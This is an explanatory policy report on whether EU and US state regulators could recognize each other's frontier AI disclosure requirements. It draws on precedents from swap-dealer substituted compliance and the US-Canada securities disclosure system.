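# Recognizing foreign AI rules: precedents from finance and trade for EU and US frontier AI disclosure duties

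## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and what would recognition mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models, must now report in writing on the same model to several governments. When OpenAI, for example, brings a new model to the European market, it must report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. California law requires it to publish a report on the same model and to send a state agency summaries of the risks from using its models in-house. From 1 January 2027, it must also report to authorities in New York and Illinois. OpenAI will presumably run one set of tests and write up the results several times.

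For decades, drug factories that ship to both sides of the Atlantic have answered to two regulators for the same production line, and aircraft makers have been in a similar position. In many such cases, one regulator has agreed to rely on the other's rules, paperwork or inspections instead of repeating the work. This is called recognition. Whether it could work between the EU and the United States for frontier AI depends first on what each law requires developers to write and who gets to read it.

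### The four laws

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This category covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison of the four laws that the AI Office can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, sets out the duties in detail, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety and security framework, which describes how they assess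 and limit severe risks, and a model report before each model goes on the market. They must also report serious incidents to the Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Office receives the framework complete and unredacted. The public may see neither the framework nor the model report, because signatories have to publish summaries only as far as is necessary to handle systemic risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

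California's statute became the template for the other two states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on "large" ones, with yearly revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's legal summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), lists four duties: to publish a frontier AI framework, to publish a report before making a new model available to others, to send catastrophic risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, and to report critical safety incidents. The digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the assessments more narrowly, as summaries of risk from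 a developer's internal use of its own models. The assessments and incident reports go to the state, while the framework and model reports are published on the company's website.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments were meant to bring the law into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws therefore closely match in whom they cover and which documents they require, though New York requires a more detailed framework and quicker incident reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer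 the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Besides incident reports, the office will collect a disclosure statement from each large developer, which California does not require. It must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, under the code section reproduced on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). These requirements start on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its main novelty as the requirement that a large developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which neither California nor New York demands. The law's coverage again matches California's. Incident reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's Attorney General,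 and both will also get a redacted copy of each audit report. The Agency also receives the summaries on internal use and a yearly disclosure statement, which a large developer must file to operate a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and the audit until January 2028, but not the published report on each new model, which must summarize the assessments a large developer made under its framework. For the first year, then, developers will presumably report to Illinois on assessments they made under the framework they wrote for California.

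Congress could preempt the three state laws. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create national disclosure duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office, the bill's preemption clause is aimed at statutes such as these three. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further step as of 9 September 2026.

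The four laws are more alike in what a developer must write than in who reads it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs through June 2026, found the same elements in nearly every scheme it examined, including a written safety framework, a risk assessment and some form of publication. Within the United States, one web page can therefore probably meet most of the publication requirements. Illinois explicitly allows a developer to put the required information in a larger document such as a system card, the technical description that developers already publish with a new model. But each state adds to what developers must file with authorities, which includes incident reports, internal-use summaries and disclosure statements.

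The EU and the American states differ more deeply, in who gets to read the disclosures. The EU regulator reads the full document, while the public gets a summary at most. In the American states, the public reads a redacted version and no authority routinely receives a fuller one. If California accepted the European model report in place of its own published one, Californians could lose a document they can now read. If the AI Office accepted the Californian report, it would be working from a text the developer had already edited for the public.

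### What recognition means

Recognition is one jurisdiction's decision to treat compliance with another's rules, documents or inspections as meeting its own requirement. The home regulator is the one whose rules or checks the other side relies on, and the host regulator is the one that relies on them. The home regulator need not be in the jurisdiction where the company is based. If California accepted a report that OpenAI had filed in Brussels, the AI Office would be the home regulator and California, where OpenAI is based, would be the host.

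Illinois has already written a limited form of recognition into law, though only for federal rules. Section 17 of SB 315, headed "Interoperability", directs the Agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state Act. Once a developer declares that it will do so, Illinois deems it compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The federal rule does not have to require reports to Illinois, so the state is prepared to give up receiving incident reports itself. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office will have a similar power for incident reporting.

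Another Illinois bill would have extended the idea to Europe by having the state recognize an EU rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced as SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, offered developers protection from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. A developer whose protocol was broadly similar to the one in the bill could meet those conditions by agreeing to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

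The two Illinois texts differ in almost everything that matters to a regulator, although they look alike. The differences become clear when we ask what the host accepts, whether acceptance is one-way or mutual, who decides and who can reverse the decision, and whether the host can still punish a company that breaks the rule.

The widest concession a host can make is to accept a foreign rule. The company follows its home rule, and the host no longer applies its own rule on that point, as Illinois would have done under SB 3444. Accepting a document is a smaller concession. The host's disclosure duty still applies, but the company can meet it with a document it wrote for its home regulator. The AI Office would be doing this if it accepted a Californian transparency report as one part of a model report. A host can also accept an inspection, meaning broadly someone else's finding that a factory,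 product or company is in order. Testing, inspection and certification against a rule is called conformity assessment. Accepting one may not involve accepting a foreign rule, because a laboratory in the home country can test a product against the host's own standard. The host then has to trust only the laboratory. The closest equivalent in the four AI laws is the Illinois audit. It would give another host limited assurance because, as METR points out, the auditor checks whether a developer followed the required procedures and does not judge whether its models are safe.

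Both Illinois provisions are unilateral. The state would rely on federal or European rules, and neither the federal government nor the EU would owe it anything in return. The European Commission also acts unilaterally when it issues an equivalence decision, which finds another country's financial rules equivalent to the EU's for a stated purpose, or an adequacy decision, which finds that a country protects personal data to a level essentially equivalent to the EU's. A mutual recognition agreement, by contrast, is a treaty-level bargain under which each side accepts specified results from the other, usually tests, certificates or inspections. As a middle way, two regulators can change their own rules in parallel, so that the effect is mutual although each could in principle undo its half alone. A unilateral decision is easier both to make and to lose, because it depends on only one government.

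The choice of who decides matters most when the home rule changes. Under SB 3444, the legislature would have made the decision once, in the statute. No official would have compared the European requirements with the Illinois ones or had the job of reviewing the decision after the EU revised its Code. SB 315 gives the work of comparison to the Agency, which may designate a federal rule only if its standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it meets several other conditions, including a comparable duty to undergo audits. The Agency must update its guidance when a rule no longer qualifies. American financial regulators make a similar formal finding, called a comparability determination, when a foreign rule achieves a result close enough to that of the host country's own rule.

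The two texts differ most on enforcement. Under section 17 of SB 315, a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule has violated the Illinois Act, and Illinois can pursue it. The same idea underlies substituted compliance, the US method that lets a foreign firm meet a US rule by obeying a comparable home rule while the US regulator keeps its power to enforce. SB 3444 had no such provision. It was enough for a developer to agree to the European requirements, and the bill did not cover a developer that then ignored them. This looks more like a drafting gap than a considered policy, but it would have left the state relying entirely on the AI Office to notice violations and act on them.

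The main precedents from other fields sort as follows.

| Precedent | What the host accepts | One way or mutual | Who decides and can withdraw | Does the host keep its power to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted compliance for foreign dealers in swaps, a type of derivative (US) | A rule | One way | The US regulator: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes |
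| Multijurisdictional Disclosure System for companies that sell securities across the border (US and Canada) | A document | Mutual in effect, through parallel rules | Each side's securities regulators | Yes, notably against fraud |
| Country-by-country reports on multinationals' profits and taxes (many countries) | A document, which tax authorities pass on to each other | Mostly mutual | The governments and tax authorities that sign the exchange agreements | Yes |
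| Equivalence decisions on financial rules (EU) | A rule, together with the home country's supervision | One way | The European Commission | It depends on the financial law in question |
| Adequacy decisions on personal data (EU) | A rule, in the sense of a whole level of protection | One way | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can strike the decision down | In part: European data protection authorities can still take up complaints |
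| Agreement on product testing (EU and US) | An inspection, often against the host's own rule | Mutual | Both governments, by treaty-level agreement | Yes |
| Inspections of medicine factories (EU and US) | An inspection | Mutual | Each side, after assessing the other's inspectorates | Yes, and it can still send its own inspectors |
| Aircraft certification (EU and US) | An inspection, in the form of the other authority's technical findings | Mutual | Both governments; the two aviation authorities run it day to day | Yes, and it can ground an aircraft |

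The table omits supervisory memoranda, a common tool, because they do not release companies from any duty and so are not recognition. These are written arrangements, usually without legal force, under which regulators share information and help each other supervise firms. But host regulators often want one in place before granting recognition, because a regulator that no longer collects a document itself needs a way to ask the home regulator about it.

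The last column varies less than the others because hosts have good reason to keep their enforcement powers. A host that accepts a foreign rule or document saves the company some work, but if it also gave up enforcement, it would have nothing to fall back on when the home regulator was slow, short of staff or mistaken. Recognition can therefore reduce the number of reports AI developers write, but it will seldom reduce the number of authorities that can fine them.

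### Same rules, or the strictest rule

Harmonization means making the rules themselves the same, as New York has largely done with California's. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's structure and repeats its language. Its statement of legislative intent, like California's (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), ties collective safety partly to developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". Yet a developer that suffers a critical safety incident in 2027 will still have to report it to both California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services, and either state can act against it if it fails to. Near-identical rules make recognition easier to justify, but New York would still have to decide that a report to California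 is enough.

A government can also recognize another's rules without adopting them. SB 3444 would have accepted the European requirements while leaving Illinois with a different and much shorter set of its own. Governments that cannot agree on one text, as seems true of Brussels and Washington on AI, can still in principle recognize parts of each other's rules.

A developer can also do without recognition by following the strictest rule everywhere. This needs no government's consent and would suit a company with one safety team and one set of documents. But none of the four laws is the strictest throughout, so the developer would have to combine the strictest parts of each. CSIS concludes that the European rules reach further than any state law, both in the models they cover and in the risks and harms they count. Following the Code alone would still not be enough, because the states require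 developers to publish documents that the Code lets them share only with the AI Office. Illinois will also require a yearly compliance audit by an outsider, while the AI Act's own text does not mandate third-party evaluations. Even after meeting the strictest requirements, the developer would have to file separately with each authority.

The approach also carries a legal risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and METR puts the maximum fine for failing to do so at $1 million per violation. If a company copies its European commitments into its Californian framework, California may therefore be able to fine it for breaking them, including commitments on risks that the state does not regulate, such as harmful manipulation.

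## How does a regulator decide that foreign rules are comparable?

US swap regulators have decided many times whether foreign rules are comparable to their own. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Congress brought swap dealers under federal regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, and extended the law to foreign business with a "direct and significant" connection to US markets. A dealer in Paris can therefore have two regulators, each with its own rules on how much capital it must hold against losses. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most swaps, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those tied to a single security or a narrow group of them. Both agencies offer foreign dealers substituted compliance, which lets a dealer meet a US requirement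 by following comparable rules in its home country. Both say they judge foreign rules by their results rather than their wording, and their published orders explain their reasoning in enough detail to check how far they do.

The CFTC first set out its approach in guidance of July 2013. According to its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) for French and German dealers, the agency would weigh a foreign rule's scope, aims and comprehensiveness, and how well the home regulator supervised and enforced it. A foreign rule did not have to be identical to count as comparable, but the CFTC would still consider whether each requirement was as comprehensive as its American counterpart. A 2016 rule on margin, the collateral that the parties to a swap post with each other, put more weight on purpose and effect.

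In September 2020 the CFTC published two more rules a day apart. One set out when foreign dealers must register and which requirements then apply to them across borders. Commissioner Kristin Johnson later cited it for the principle that the agency should respect other countries' authority and focus on significant risks to the US financial system. The other, *Capital Requirements of Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2020), contained Regulation 23.106, the procedure for recognizing foreign rules on capital and financial reporting.

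### The procedure under Regulation 23.106

The regulation covers dealers that no US banking regulator supervises, because the CFTC sets the capital rules for those dealers. A foreign dealer may apply for a comparability determination, as may a trade association on behalf of its members or the foreign regulator that directly supervises the dealers.

The applicant has to do much of the comparing. The CFTC requires it to describe what the home rules are meant to achieve and how they deal with each element of the US rules, including how capital is calculated and whether that method follows international standards. It must also describe the home regulator's ability to supervise firms and enforce the rules. By filing, the applicant vouches that the foreign laws are final and in force and that its account of them is accurate and complete. The CFTC later summarizes the foreign law itself and gives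 the applicant that summary to correct, warning that a determination based on an inaccurate description may not be valid.

The Commission may then consider all relevant factors, mainly the scope and objectives of the foreign rules, whether they achieve comparable outcomes, and whether the home regulator can supervise and enforce them. It may also consider whether the two regulators have a supervisory memorandum, which the CFTC treats as helpful and the SEC treats as a precondition.

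If the Commission is satisfied, it issues an order and can attach any conditions it thinks appropriate. Each dealer that intends to rely on the order must file a notice saying so and stating that it is subject to the foreign rules and complies with them. CFTC staff discuss the notice with the dealer, check that it can meet the conditions and send a letter of confirmation. The CFTC then treats the dealer as complying with the American rules as long as it follows the foreign ones, but can still examine the dealer and take action against it.

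### The European capital case

Three trade associations, including the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, applied on 24 September 2021 for a comparability determination covering dealers in France and Germany. The commissioners approved the CFTC's *Notice of Proposed Order and Request for Comment* (2023) on 7 June 2023 and published it on 27 June. They made the final determination on 24 June 2024, two years and nine months after the application. The British application took more than three years, since the same associations had filed it in May 2021, according to the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) for British dealers. The agency completed both determinations together with those for Japan and Mexico. These four were its first under Regulation 23.106, and they made 15 dealers eligible for substituted compliance.

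Only three of the 15 came under the EU order, all of them European arms of American banks: Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. A fourth, Goldman Sachs Paris, had dropped out. When the CFTC published its proposal, the firm was applying in Europe for authorization as a credit institution, which would have put it under the EU's capital rules for banks. Further talks with the authorities showed that, from 31 March 2024, the firm had to follow a separate and simpler EU framework for investment firms. The trade associations had not described that framework in their application, and the CFTC had not assessed it.

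Goldman Sachs Paris therefore applied on its own on 3 September 2024. It received the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2026) 20 months later, on 12 May 2026, and is so far the only dealer covered. A dealer under the same EU framework in another member state would have to apply separately, because the CFTC examined only French law and the French supervisor. Part of the framework is a directive, which each member state writes into its own law.

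All five commissioners voted for the 2024 order. The trade associations also supported it and made technical comments on the notices dealers would have to send. Commissioner Caroline Pham had raised concerns about those notices at the proposal stage and thanked the staff for addressing them. The main objections came from Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

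### Outcomes or line by line?

The CFTC judges whether foreign capital rules as a whole are comparable "in purpose and effect". It calls this method "principles-based" and "holistic" and denies that it compares rules line by line. It argues that capital rules have many parts that work together, so even countries that follow the same international standards for banks will differ in the details.

The Goldman Sachs case shows how different comparable rules can be. Under the CFTC approach used for comparison, a dealer must hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets and meet several other minimums. The EU framework for investment firms requires the highest of three figures: a flat €750,000, a quarter of the previous year's overheads, or the sum of several "K-factors", which are charges for particular risks such as a trading partner's default. These rules would have failed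 a line-by-line comparison, but the CFTC found the two systems comparable because both make a dealer hold enough good-quality capital to absorb losses. It also noted in the EU's favor that the EU separately requires dealers to keep liquid assets, which the American rules do not.

Although the CFTC accepted a different formula for capital, it also required the firm to hold at least $20 million in common equity, the most dependable kind of capital. That minimum comes from the American rules. It may make little practical difference, since the firm told the agency that its actual requirement would probably be well above the European minimum of €750,000.

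The CFTC compared the rules on warning notices almost clause by clause. American dealers must alert the agency when their capital falls below 120 percent of the minimum, or when the excess over the minimum shrinks by 30 percent. The CFTC found no sufficiently comparable requirement in the EU framework. It also found no explicit duty to report out-of-date books or large failures to post margin, or to give notice before owners withdraw a lot of capital.

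The CFTC then filled some of these gaps by requiring notice of the 30 percent drop, the book-keeping failures and the margin failures. It did not require notice of a fall below 120 percent. Nor did it require notice of the withdrawals, because they would appear in the firm's financial reports and the French supervisor monitors its capital. For a similar reason, it excused the firm from sending data on the performance of its risk models, which European regulators approve and review. Whatever the agency calls its method, it evidently finds the gaps by comparing individual requirements and uses the outcomes test to decide which gaps matter.

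The 2024 order for French and German dealers has 26 conditions, which the CFTC itself sorts as follows.

| Purpose of the condition | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To limit the order to dealers under the EU rules that the CFTC examined | 7 | The dealer must be organized and domiciled in France or Germany |
| To alert the CFTC to particular events | 10 | The dealer must report within 24 hours if its home regulator tells it that it has broken the capital rules |
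| To give the CFTC copies of reports prepared for European purposes | 2 | The dealer must send its audited annual accounts in English |
| To impose duties in line with the CFTC's own | 5 | The dealer must hold at least $20 million in common equity |
| To administer the scheme | 2 | The dealer must file its documents electronically |

Better Markets called the conditions a "de facto admission" that the European rules were not comparable, and accused the CFTC of rewriting EU law instead of assessing it. The CFTC replied that Regulation 23.106 expressly allows conditions, and that most of these establish who is eligible or keep the agency informed rather than make up for gaps.

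By the CFTC's own count, that is true of 21 of the 26 conditions. But four of the ten notices also use triggers from American rules, such as the 30 percent drop in excess capital, which brings the number of conditions modeled on US requirements to at least nine. Chairman Rostin Behnam, who supported the order, acknowledged that where a foreign country had no comparable requirement on an issue, the CFTC added a condition to impose "an equally stringent standard", which sounds more like matching rules than comparing outcomes.

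Better Markets was right about what some of the conditions do, but that does not mean the CFTC should have refused the application. Conditions let an agency accept a foreign capital regime while requiring a notice that the regime lacks. Without them, the agency would have to reject the whole regime over the missing notice or accept the gap.

They also leave a good deal of paperwork in place. Under the 2026 order, the CFTC requires certain reports monthly that the EU requires only quarterly. They must be in English, with balances in dollars, and are due within 35 days of the month's end. The firm can use the European forms and its home accounting standards, so it avoids a second method of calculating capital and a second format for these reports, but it still has to file them in the United States.

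### The SEC's version

SEC Rule 3a71-6 allows substituted compliance for matters such as capital, record-keeping and internal supervision, but never for the prohibitions on fraud. In its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2020) for German dealers, the SEC promised a "holistic approach" that would not depend on "requirement-by-requirement similarity". The application came from the German regulator, BaFin, and did not cover capital or margin. BaFin's completed application was dated 6 November 2020. The SEC published it with a proposed order a week later and issued the final order on 22 December. The two regulators had presumably done most of the comparing before the formal filing.

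Disputes over what a swap is worth show most clearly how an outcomes test works. Under the American rule, a dealer must promptly report any dispute above $20 million that has lasted three or five business days, depending on the trading partner. Under the European rule, it must report at least monthly on disputes above €15 million that have lasted at least 15 business days. If a dealer and its client disagree by $30 million and settle after ten business days, only the American rule requires a report. The SEC still found the outcomes comparable, provided that dealers send it the same reports they send to European authorities. It accepted that it would not hear about some disputes that an American dealer would have to report.

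The SEC also considered the purpose of its rule. American dealers must tell trading partners whether either side is an insured bank or a certain type of financial company, because special US insolvency procedures could then apply. German law has no such duty, and the SEC at first proposed to keep applying its own. After industry comments, it dropped the requirement for trading partners outside the United States, since the American procedures would not affect most of them.

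But the SEC also used the word "holistic" to justify requiring dealers to follow more foreign law. It proposed to accept German and EU rules on confirming trades only if a dealer followed both derivatives law and investment services law. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, asked it to drop the investment services requirements because the CFTC had relied on the derivatives rules alone. The SEC refused, saying a holistic comparison should cover all the relevant foreign law. It also rejected the group's request for a shorter list of risk management provisions. Dealers had to obey these European laws anyway, but a longer list gave them more ways to lose their good standing in the United States.

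The SEC's *Amended and Restated Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2021) replaced the 2020 German order in October 2021, so the earlier text now matters mainly for its reasoning. The scheme is still in use. The SEC's *Substituted Compliance Notices*, a public list of firms that have notified the agency that they intend to rely on one of its orders, includes Morgan Stanley Europe in January 2026.

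### The argument over outcomes tests

The case for an outcomes test is partly practical. A host regulator that required matching provisions could recognize only countries that had already copied its rules, and recognition saves firms the least there. An outcomes test also allows the regulator to recognize a foreign rule that achieves the same goal more effectively. Behnam noted that the CFTC had sometimes found foreign standards stricter than its own.

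Better Markets objected that the test was "insufficiently rigorous" and left too much room for unwarranted findings. Officials who can weigh everything together can excuse almost any single difference, and an outsider will find it hard to show that they got the balance wrong. The CFTC answered that it had explained its analysis in detail, and its orders do set out the differences and the reasons for accepting them. Those explanations make its decisions easier to criticize, but the decisions still depend on the agency's judgment.

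The CFTC's response to a comment about flip clauses illustrates how a regulator judges comparability. A flip clause in a swap moves the dealer's claim on collateral behind all others if the dealer defaults. William Harrington, who commented on the proposal as an individual, wanted the CFTC to bar European dealers from signing swaps with such clauses. He argued that American margin rules dealt with the danger but foreign ones exempted many of the swaps concerned. The CFTC acknowledged that margin rules differ in scope, but replied that the American and European capital rules both require more capital against a swap without collateral, so the difference in margin rules did not make the capital rules incomparable.

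The agencies also check less than the word "outcome" implies. The CFTC says its staff read the European laws, verified the application's citations, obtained translations where necessary and reviewed how the home regulators monitor and discipline firms. This careful review mostly produces a forecast of what the rules should achieve. Measured outcomes would include how much capital dealers actually held in a bad year, or how often the home regulator caught a breach.

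Better Markets also argued that foreign rules may work differently in practice than in theory, that lawmakers may later change them, and that a home regulator that enforces them well today may not do so later. The group therefore asked for immediate notice of changes to the foreign regime and periodic reports on the results of home supervision and enforcement. The final order requires dealers to report material changes to European rules or supervision, even proposed ones, but none of its 26 conditions requires the periodic reports.

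This omission matters because a foreign law can change while the order stays in place. In its German order, the SEC defined the European laws to include later amendments, so a dealer follows the amended version unless the SEC intervenes. The host regulator can sometimes anticipate a change. In its 2026 order, the CFTC described a new European method of calculating market risk that was planned for January 2027.

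American and European capital rules both draw on the international bank standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and the CFTC relied on this common source repeatedly when it compared them. Other fields may lack such a source, and without one, a finding of comparable outcomes would depend much more on the host regulator's own judgment.

### Why a firm cannot volunteer

Even after the CFTC has found a foreign rule comparable, a dealer that the rule does not legally bind "may not voluntarily comply" with it in place of the American rules. Goldman Sachs Paris, for example, could not have kept applying the EU's bank capital rules by choice after March 2024 in order to use the first European order. It had to wait for a finding on the rules that governed it.

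The condition matters even though the firm would have held the same capital either way, because the CFTC's finding covers a rule together with the regulator that enforces it. A firm that complied voluntarily could stop at any time, and the home regulator would have no power to make it continue or to punish it, so the host would be relying on supervision that did not exist. For the same reason, the condition could be an obstacle for a voluntary instrument such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

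The SEC has a similar condition, that a dealer is "subject to and complies with" the relevant foreign law. It applies this condition to individual activities, so the same firm can use the order for one trade but not for another. For example, a German dealer cannot use the order for business it does through a branch outside the EU that the European rules do not cover. Where the order relies on the EU's investment-services rules, the swap must also count as a "financial instrument" under European law, and the trading partner as a "client". Where European law divides supervision among several countries, BaFin must be the authority responsible.

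A dealer can sometimes choose to be bound by the foreign law. European rules exempt dealers from certain documentation duties toward "eligible counterparties", broadly other large financial institutions. To use substituted compliance for the matching American duties, a dealer must not treat its trading partners as eligible counterparties. Once it gives up the exemption, the European duties presumably bind it like any others and BaFin can enforce them.

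The SEC stretched the principle in one place. German law requires dealers to have internal systems for complying with German and EU rules, but not American ones. The SEC accepted those systems only if a dealer runs them as though German law also required compliance with the American rules that still apply to the dealer directly. BaFin, the German regulator, could hardly enforce that requirement, because it exists only as a condition of the SEC's order.

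### When a foreign breach becomes an American one

The SEC explains that substituted compliance is an alternative way of meeting the American requirement, which still applies to the dealer. If the dealer relies on the German rule instead and breaks it, the dealer has violated US law and the SEC can act against it. The breach does not automatically cancel the order, so other German dealers can keep using it.

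The CFTC's regulation has the same effect. If a dealer fails to meet its home capital rules, the agency can bring a case under the American rules, and it says it need not wait for the home regulator to find a violation. In principle, it could conclude that a dealer had broken French law even if the French supervisor was silent or disagreed.

For firms, this can make a foreign breach more expensive than it would be at home. The law firm Gibson Dunn warns in *The SEC's Security-Based Swap "Substituted Compliance" Regime* (2025) that the conditions refer to one another, so one breach of a foreign rule can violate several American rules. The firm's *SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025) reports that SEC examiners check whether firms comply with the substituted compliance orders, and that the agency had recently brought a first enforcement action in the area.

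The CFTC also requires dealers to report some problems themselves. Goldman Sachs Paris must tell the agency within 24 hours if a European regulator informs the firm that it has broken the capital rules. It must also tell the agency within 24 hours if the French supervisor orders it to hold more capital or restricts its business, even if it has not broken any rule.

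## Can a regulator accept a foreign disclosure document as it stands?

Under the CFTC's order, Goldman Sachs Paris can follow European capital rules but must still prepare monthly reports for the agency. Since 1991, the SEC has spared many Canadian companies most of this kind of extra paperwork through the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS). They can sell securities to American investors, and report to them every year, using documents written largely for Canadian regulators. Canadian regulators adopted a matching system for American companies, also in 1991.

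Until then, most Canadian companies that listed or sold securities in the United States had to use the same forms as American companies. In his *Opening Statement* at the meeting where the SEC adopted the system, chairman Richard Breeden (1991) said that double filing raised companies' costs and could lead them to leave shareholders out of some offers.

### How a Canadian document becomes an American filing

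Suppose a mining company in Toronto wants to sell new shares in Canada and the United States. It must be organized in Canada and qualify as a "foreign private issuer". A foreign company loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and its management, assets or administration are also mainly American. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the company must also have reported to Canadian regulators for at least 12 months and be current in its reports, and outside investors must hold at least $75 million of its shares. The original requirements were higher. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) lists them as 36 months of reporting, a total market value of at least C$360 million, and at least C$75 million in shares held by outside investors.

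The company writes its prospectus, which describes the business and the offer, under Canadian rules. It then files the prospectus with the SEC under Form F-10, a cover form that adds a few disclosures that the SEC requires. The SEC ordinarily leaves review of the document to Canadian regulators, so the American registration can take effect in as little as three or four business days, according to *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a guide by the law firm MLT Aikins.

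After the sale, the company must report regularly to American investors. Each year it files Form 40-F, which contains its Canadian annual information form, audited accounts and management's discussion of the results. The SEC accepts two years of audited accounts, as Canadian rules ordinarily require, although it asks most other foreign companies for three. Between annual reports, the company sends the SEC whatever it has made public in Canada.

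The SEC has several cover forms, and its conditions vary with the transaction.

| Form | Use | Main conditions for the Canadian company | Must it reconcile Canadian-standard accounts with US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-7 | Offering existing shareholders the right to buy more securities | 36 months of reporting and 12 months on a major Canadian exchange | No |
| F-8 and F-80 | Issuing securities in a takeover or merger | As for F-7, usually with C$75 million in outside hands; Americans must hold less than 25% (F-8) or 40% (F-80) | No |
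| F-10 | Selling most kinds of securities, including shares | 12 months of reporting and $75 million in outside hands | Yes |
| 40-F | Annual report | Generally, eligibility for F-10 | Usually |

The last column refers to reconciliation, a calculation that long limited how far the SEC would rely on foreign documents. A company shows, item by item, what the profit and shareholders' equity it reported under its home accounting rules would have been under US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The SEC waives this requirement for rights offers and takeovers, where the company would otherwise probably leave out its American shareholders, but kept it for new shares.

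Breeden had little doubt about the quality of Canadian accounts. He worried that investors compare earnings when choosing between shares, and that US and Canadian accounting rules could give different figures for the same company. He hoped experience would show whether the calculation was worth its cost, and said he would propose that the requirement expire after two years. The SEC's manual still listed the requirement for share offerings in 2008.

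### Who answers for an accepted document?

The SEC gave up the first review of the document but kept its power to punish a false one. Breeden stressed that the criminal and civil antifraud laws would apply in full to any security offered or traded in the United States under the system. A company can therefore still be sued in the United States if its Canadian prospectus misleads investors, even if the prospectus covers every topic that Canadian rules require.

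Canadian companies also have to make it easier for the SEC to take legal action against them. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), the system includes no deference on enforcement. A company that uses it must appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, accept service of administrative subpoenas, and promise to help SEC staff with their inquiries. Most other foreign companies that report to the SEC do not have to appoint such an agent. The SEC gives Canadian companies' documents the most generous treatment and gets firmer legal access in return, which seems sensible because it has not read the documents in advance.

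The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Companion Policy to National Instrument 71-101* (2006), which gives guidance on the system, warns that a breach of an American requirement may also count as a breach of its Canadian equivalent. Similarly, a swap dealer's breach of a foreign requirement can violate American law.

The United States still accepts the Canadian disclosure document, but it has added requirements. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC applied much of it to the Canadian filers. Executives must now personally certify their companies' annual reports, which must also include disclosures about internal controls and several other items that Canadian rules may not require. Auditors must meet American independence rules. The Act also made the Canadian companies' filings subject to staff review, as other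 companies' filings are.

### Why the system stopped at Canada

In a January 1986 letter to the chairman of the Ontario Securities Commission, the SEC (1986) proposed that officials from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom meet to agree on disclosure documents for certain offerings by "world class" companies. When the SEC published a formal proposal in 1989, Canada was the only other country included.

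Canada was the easiest partner. Its companies were the largest group of foreign issuers in American public markets, with more than 100 listings and 54 registered offerings worth about $11.9 billion in 1989 and 1990. Its disclosure rules had the same purpose as the American ones, its accounting standards were well developed, and the two countries had signed a memorandum on enforcement in 1988. The SEC called Canada the "logical first partner", which implies that it expected to add other countries later.

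The Canadian Bar Association's *Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS)* (1999), a letter to the SEC's chairman, opposed abolishing the system, which the association understood the SEC to be considering. SEC staff were apparently moving from agreements with individual countries to common international disclosure standards. The association conceded that nobody would probably build such a bilateral system if it did not already exist, but saw no reason to discard one that companies on both sides of the border used, and the SEC kept it.

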